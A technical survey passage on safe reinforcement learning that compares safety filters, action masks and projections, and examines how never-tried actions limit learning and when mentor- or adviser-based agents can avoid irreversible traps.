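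A stronger condition does guarantee local Lipschitz continuity. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) proves this for a smooth filter problem whose binding constraints are always linearly independent, meaning that no constraint's direction is a combination of the others'. The wedge example fails this condition because both boundaries have the same direction at x = 0. Designers can't always check the condition in advance, and *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that standard filters may therefore change their output abruptly.

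Agrawal and colleagues restore continuity by shrinking the allowed set. They start from a fallback that is always safe and changes smoothly with the state, and measure its distance to the nearest constraint. The filter then allows only actions within that distance of the fallback. In effect, it moves from the fallback toward the agent's proposal until it reaches the proposal or the edge of this ball. They prove that the filtered action is Lipschitz, with constant

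L_proposal + 2·L_fallback + L_radius

where the three terms are the Lipschitz constants of the proposal, the fallback and the radius of the ball.

The fallback determines how many safe actions this excludes. If the allowed forces run from −1 to 0.5, a fallback of 0.4 leaves only the range from 0.3 to 0.5, while a fallback of −0.25 leaves the whole range. When the allowed set has no interior, the radius is zero and the filter always takes the fallback. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a less restrictive shape for the set but have not proved that it gives a Lipschitz filter. *Constructive Safety Control* (2024) instead replaces the original constraints with linear ones along directions chosen so that the binding constraints never become degenerate. This lets the designer fix the Lipschitz constant in advance.

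Other designers allow some violation of the constraints. *Power System CBFs* (2026) proves that a filter is locally Lipschitz if it penalizes the square of any shortfall instead of forbidding it. With a penalty weight of 100, a vehicle that needs to gain 1 and has brakes of strength b = 1 applies a force of 0.99, so it falls short by one percent. The force never exceeds 5, however weak the brakes are. As with softmax, the designer gets a smooth response by giving up the guarantee that the agent never takes a forbidden action.

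### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Even a Lipschitz projection can hinder training by removing the slope the agent needs to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing. All forbidden actions on a line perpendicular to the boundary of the allowed set project to the same safe action, so they earn the same reward. For example, if forces above 0.5 become 0.5, the agent can't tell from its rewards that proposing 0.6 is closer to a good action than proposing 0.9.

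Designers can build the projection into the environment or into the policy. If it is in the environment, the agent learns the values of its original proposals. A perfect estimate of these values is flat in the perpendicular direction, but errors in the estimate may leave some slope and accidentally help the agent learn. If the projection is in the policy, the agent learns the values of the projected actions and calculates how those values change with its proposals. The derivative of the projection is zero in the perpendicular direction, so aliasing always affects the update.

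Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values. For stochastic policies, the training updates are also identical if the algorithm learns state values rather than action values. For deterministic policies, the two designs can lead to different results.

Experiments compared putting the projection in the environment with putting it in the policy on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Each setting had seven training runs. With a stochastic policy, both designs performed equally well, as expected from the proof. With a deterministic policy, putting the projection in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where putting it in the policy did slightly better. Several runs with the projection in the policy never converged.

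A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the projected action can restore the missing slope. For the design with projection in the policy, Markgraf and colleagues tried an immediate penalty and a second value estimate that predicts future penalties. With the better of these two penalties, this design matched or beat the penalized version of the other design in every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Both designs carry out only safe actions, so the choice between them affects learning and computing time, but the probability of carrying out an unsafe action stays at zero.

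### The methods compared

In the table, additive continuity means a bound on total variation and multiplicative continuity means a bound on the log-ratio, unless otherwise noted. An asterisk marks an entry that relies on the original derivations above.

| Method | Exact zeros | Additive continuity | Multiplicative continuity | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | Yes, for actions not rated best | No | No | Values to within half the gap |
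| Softmax, or a KL penalty with a full-support reference | No | Yes | Yes | The value gap, to limit residual risk |
| KL penalty with zeros in a fixed reference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which actions to exclude |
| Fixed mask, or a shield from a fixed model | Yes | Yes | Yes, on allowed actions | Which actions are catastrophic, or which transitions are possible |
| Sparsemax | Yes, while the agent rates the action low enough | Yes, but weaker with many supported actions | No | That the gap is at least α + 2ε |
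| Top-k, top-p or min-p | Yes, for some actions | No | No | Only the model's probabilities, which don't show what is catastrophic |
| Hard threshold on estimated risk | Yes | No, it jumps by m* | No | Risks to within e |
| Tapered threshold with a fixed fallback | Yes | Yes, within ε/(2τ) + e/w* | No, but an upper limit remains* | Risks to within e, and a safe fallback |
| Softmax mixed with a fixed backup under a risk budget | Only with no budget to spare | Yes, with budget to spare* | Yes, with budget to spare* | Estimated risks, and a safe backup |
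| Projection onto a changing allowed set | Yes | In distance moved, if the binding constraints stay independent | No | The constraints in each state |
| Soft filter with a penalty for violations | No | In distance moved | Not in general | The constraints, and how much violation is acceptable |

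## What a learner loses when an action is never tried

Setting an action's probability to zero also stops the agent from learning about that action. Suppose a designer masks the file agent's delete command. The user later sets up automatic backups and would now reward the agent for clearing the disk. Because the agent never deletes anything, it earns the same rewards as it would if deletion were still permanent. However long it runs, it can't learn from those rewards that the mask is out of date.

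Under some learning rules, an action with zero probability stays at zero however good it is. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one such rule, replicator dynamics, in which each action's probability grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its current size. A probability that starts positive stays positive for any finite time.

### Why convergence results need every action

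Q-learning changes its estimate for an action only when the agent takes that action. Its guarantees therefore depend on μ_min, the long-run share of steps the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) calls this pair the information bottleneck. According to *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020), the number of steps needed to guarantee accurate estimates grows in proportion to 1/μ_min, and this dependence can't be improved in general.

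Suppose the file agent trains on test files that someone restores after each deletion. Lowering the softmax temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes deletion about 18,000 times rarer, so the guarantee requires about 18,000 times as many steps. The expected number of deletions over the whole training run stays the same, because the agent still needs just as many to learn what deletion is worth.

If the agent never deletes, μ_min (the smallest long-run share of steps spent on any state-action pair) is zero and the guarantee is vacuous, as *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out. Giving every action a positive probability fixes this only if the agent can recover from a deletion. If deletion is permanent, the agent spends every step after the first deletion without files, so its long-run share of steps spent editing is zero, and μ_min is still zero.

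An accurate simulator removes the problem, because the agent can sample any action in any state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with learning from a fixed set of records, where limited coverage is a fundamental difficulty. Incomplete records can still be useful. *The Efficacy of Pessimism* notes that an expert who already avoids bad actions may provide more informative data than an ordinary policy with the same μ_min. The learner then relies on the expert's judgement about the missing actions.

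### Evaluating one policy from another's records

Developers often want to know how well a new policy would do before they run it. A standard method, inverse propensity scoring, reweights the rewards in an existing log. If π_log is the policy that produced the log and π is the new one, the estimate is the average over the log of

r · π(a|s) / π_log(a|s)

This is correct on average if π_log gives positive probability to every action that π might take. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) calls this condition full support, but it doesn't require π_log to give every action positive probability. Two policies with the same mask satisfy it, so developers can use one policy's log to evaluate the other.

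If the condition fails, the estimate leaves out the expected reward from the missing actions. Suppose editing has a reward of 1 and deletion has a reward of −1,000. The old policy always edits, and the new one deletes with probability 0.01 and otherwise edits. The new policy's true average reward is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, but the estimate is 0.99.

If the old policy leaves a small probability on deletion, the estimate is correct on average but still unreliable. When that probability is 0.000033, a log of 10,000 decisions has a 72 percent chance of containing no deletions, in which case the estimate again does not reflect the danger. If the log contains one deletion, it gets a weight of about 300 and lowers the estimate by 30, three times the correct amount.

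Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, consider three remedies: restricting the actions, restricting the policies, and extrapolating the missing rewards. A developer who extrapolates has to guess what deletion would do and can't use the log to check that guess.

### Traps

A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines it as a state after which the agent's regret, its total shortfall against the best policy, must grow in proportion to time.

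Her example has two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per step and action b leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent with no other information must choose a with the same probability x in both worlds on its first step. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − x in the first world and x in the second, so the risk is at least 50 percent in one of them. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because its first informative observation may come only after it has entered the trap.

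Kosoy observes that algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### The theorem on curiosity

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including ones that never reset and whose rules change over time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, with probability 1, the value of its policy approaches the best value still achievable from its current position. This is the lenient standard mentioned earlier, which an agent can meet even in a trap.

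The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value eventually stays at least some fixed amount below the maximum. This assumption is called No Heaven. If 1 were the highest possible reward, the file agent would violate it by editing forever. If rewards could reach 2 but no strategy came close to earning that much in the long run, the assumption would hold.

Under this assumption, for any event E, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either eventually cause or undergo E, or reach a time after which E is inaccessible. E stays accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following some fixed computable strategy for k steps would bring about E with probability above some fixed positive number. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

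Suppose the agent has deleted everything n times on test files and never does so again. Suppose also that another environment behaves exactly like the real one until deletion number n + 1, after which every reward is the maximum. This environment is computable, and the agent's experience is the same in both. An agent that never deletes again would miss the maximum rewards there, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying deletion, and every other computable strategy, infinitely often. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of being fatal, the agent's probability of surviving is zero, for the same reason that a fixed minimum probability of deletion makes deletion certain eventually.

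If the earlier cooling schedule lowers the temperature fast enough to keep the total risk of deletion below δ forever, the agent probably never deletes anything. By the theorem, such an agent can't be strongly asymptotically optimal over this class of environments while deletion remains accessible and No Heaven holds.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that approach the best value only on average over time. They also show that three known agents of these kinds keep trying everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

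The theorem leaves two ways to avoid the loss. The first is a mask outside the agent that makes deletion inaccessible, so that proposing it has no effect. The agent is then "incapacitated" only in a harmless sense, provided that the mask also blocks every other route to the same loss. The second is to give up the guarantee for some environments. A designer can rule out in advance that deletion leads to paradise, which removes the agent's reason to try it, but that assumption is itself prior knowledge about deletion.

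A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring when it expects another attempt to lower its reward. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or earns 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action on the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, the expected value of another attempt is below 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the uncertain action starts earning 1 at step 200, the agent loses half of the available reward from then on.

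Such an agent isn't necessarily cautious. Suppose an unfamiliar command either destroys the files or doubles the file agent's future rewards for editing, and the agent earns nothing on the step when it uses the command. Success is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 10 for carrying on as before. An agent that maximizes expected discounted reward will try the command even if it puts the risk of destruction at 44 percent.

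### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee defers goes to zero and that in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, and it left 6.7 percent of its steps to the mentor. The proof shows only that Mentee explores safely if the mentor is safe, so Mentee may still walk into a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

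### Kosoy's adviser

Kosoy's agent has a stricter rule for acting alone. At each step, it can act directly or delegate the choice to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run.
- It takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than g, for a fixed g > 0.

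The adviser may otherwise behave badly. For example, if no action leads to a trap, an adviser who chooses uniformly at random qualifies for any g less than 1 divided by the number of actions.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's policy. One of them must be true, and the numbers of states and actions must be finite. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. It delegates to the adviser whenever, under any remaining hypothesis, the adviser has zero probability of taking the agent's intended action in the current state. The agent updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a cut-off η.

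The agent thus uses the support of the adviser's policy to learn which actions are safe. In the two-world example, it delegates at first because each action is a trap in one of the worlds. The adviser takes the safe action, and the agent immediately learns which world it is in.

Kosoy measures regret on a scale where the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1. For discount factors close enough to 1, she proves that

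regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/g + A) · (t + 1) · (1−γ)]^(1/4)

where C is a constant, A is the number of actions and t reflects the cost of recoverable mistakes. As γ approaches 1, the regret goes to zero even though the environment contains traps. The limit on delegations grows only as (1−γ)^(−1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many.

The bound is far from practical. With 100 hypotheses, the factor N⁶ is a trillion. Even if every other factor except 1−γ were 1, including C, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) would have to exceed a trillion steps before the bound fell below 1, the largest possible regret.

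The agent can still enter a trap, because it may discard the true hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses, this happens with probability at most η(N−1). Lowering η reduces that risk, but the proof's limit on the expected number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/η. Making the risk target a thousand times stricter therefore raises that limit a thousandfold. For softmax, the same change adds only 6.9 to the logarithm in the temperature limit, but softmax meets the target only if the agent already values the catastrophic action correctly.

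Later work relaxes the requirement of finitely many states. In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues show that in general an algorithm must either ask its mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned when mistakes are harmless. Their work on irreversible dynamics extends this result to earning high reward in infinitely many states. They assume that what is right in one state is a good guide to what is right in similar states. Their upper bound on total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions used to compare states. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

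### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids dangerous trials by collecting all data with a policy π_safe that is supposed to stay within a known set of safe states. This policy doesn't have to be good, but it must be random enough to explore that set. It can come from hand-written rules, an existing controller or a record of safe behaviour.

The agent then learns action values from the soft Bellman equation for a KL penalty, and its final policy is the usual KL-regularized one. The reference policy mixes π_safe with a small share of uniformly random choice. Lim and colleagues add the random share to keep the KL divergence finite, and they point out that it doesn't affect data collection, which uses π_safe itself. But it gives every action positive probability in the formula for the final policy.

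The agent never updates its estimate for an action it hasn't tried, so the starting estimate can matter a great deal. Suppose π_safe edits with probability 0.6 and asks with probability 0.4, the random share is 1 percent, β = 1, and the estimate for deletion stays at its starting value of 0. The final policy then deletes about three times in a million steps. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes none of the true value gaps, but it makes the values of editing and asking negative while the estimate for deletion stays at 0. The final policy then deletes with probability 0.54. Leaving out the random share solves this, because the probability of deletion then stays at exactly zero in both cases.

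The experiments used two simple tasks, with five training runs for each setting. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes and earns 1 at the goal. The hand-written policy gave zero probability to actions leading into holes. Both the new method and ordinary Q-learning used data from this policy to improve on it, and the new method learned faster and more consistently. The estimates for untried actions stayed at 0, which is cautious here because no reward is negative.

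In CartPole, the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps. Lim and colleagues counted angles beyond 9 degrees as unsafe, and an episode ended beyond 12. They compared their method with up to six others. With two discrete actions, their method consistently reached the best possible performance, while most of the others failed or were unstable. With continuous forces, it learned well from a policy that imitated a hand-designed controller, but poorly from a policy fitted to recorded data. It had a lower rate of unsafe episodes than the other methods at most levels of reward, but it didn't eliminate them. The paper plots these comparisons as curves and doesn't include a table of failure rates. A fallen pole only ends the episode, so the task doesn't test what happens when a mistake is permanent.

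### Whether any method removes the need to know the danger

In Kosoy's two worlds, a method can do better than chance on the first step only if something it uses differs between the worlds before the agent acts. Her method uses an adviser who takes a in one world and b in the other. An adviser who chose between them at random in both worlds would give the agent no warning and violate the first condition. Mentee and the algorithms by Plaut and colleagues depend on their mentors in the same way. Safe-Support Q-Learning needs a different π_safe in each world, so whoever builds the policy or selects the safe records must know which action to leave out.

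Other methods also rely on this knowledge. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a shield that learns to estimate whether the agent can still return to its starting states, but an oracle labels the irreversible states for it. The learned action masks discussed earlier come from a classifier trained on the true list of valid actions. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator needs a demonstrator whose policy belongs to a known countable class.

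All of these methods still need prior knowledge, but some can use it in a form that is easier to supply. A mentor doesn't have to list the fatal actions or explain why they are fatal. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions without recognizing the danger, only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar.

A learner therefore can't tell from a mentor's record whether an untried action is fatal or merely unfamiliar. Kosoy's second condition requires that in every state the adviser sometimes takes one of the best actions, so at least one of them is never missing from the record. If the file agent's mentor has never thought of a better way to organize the files, that condition fails, and an agent that acts alone only when the mentor might have taken the same action will never try the better way.
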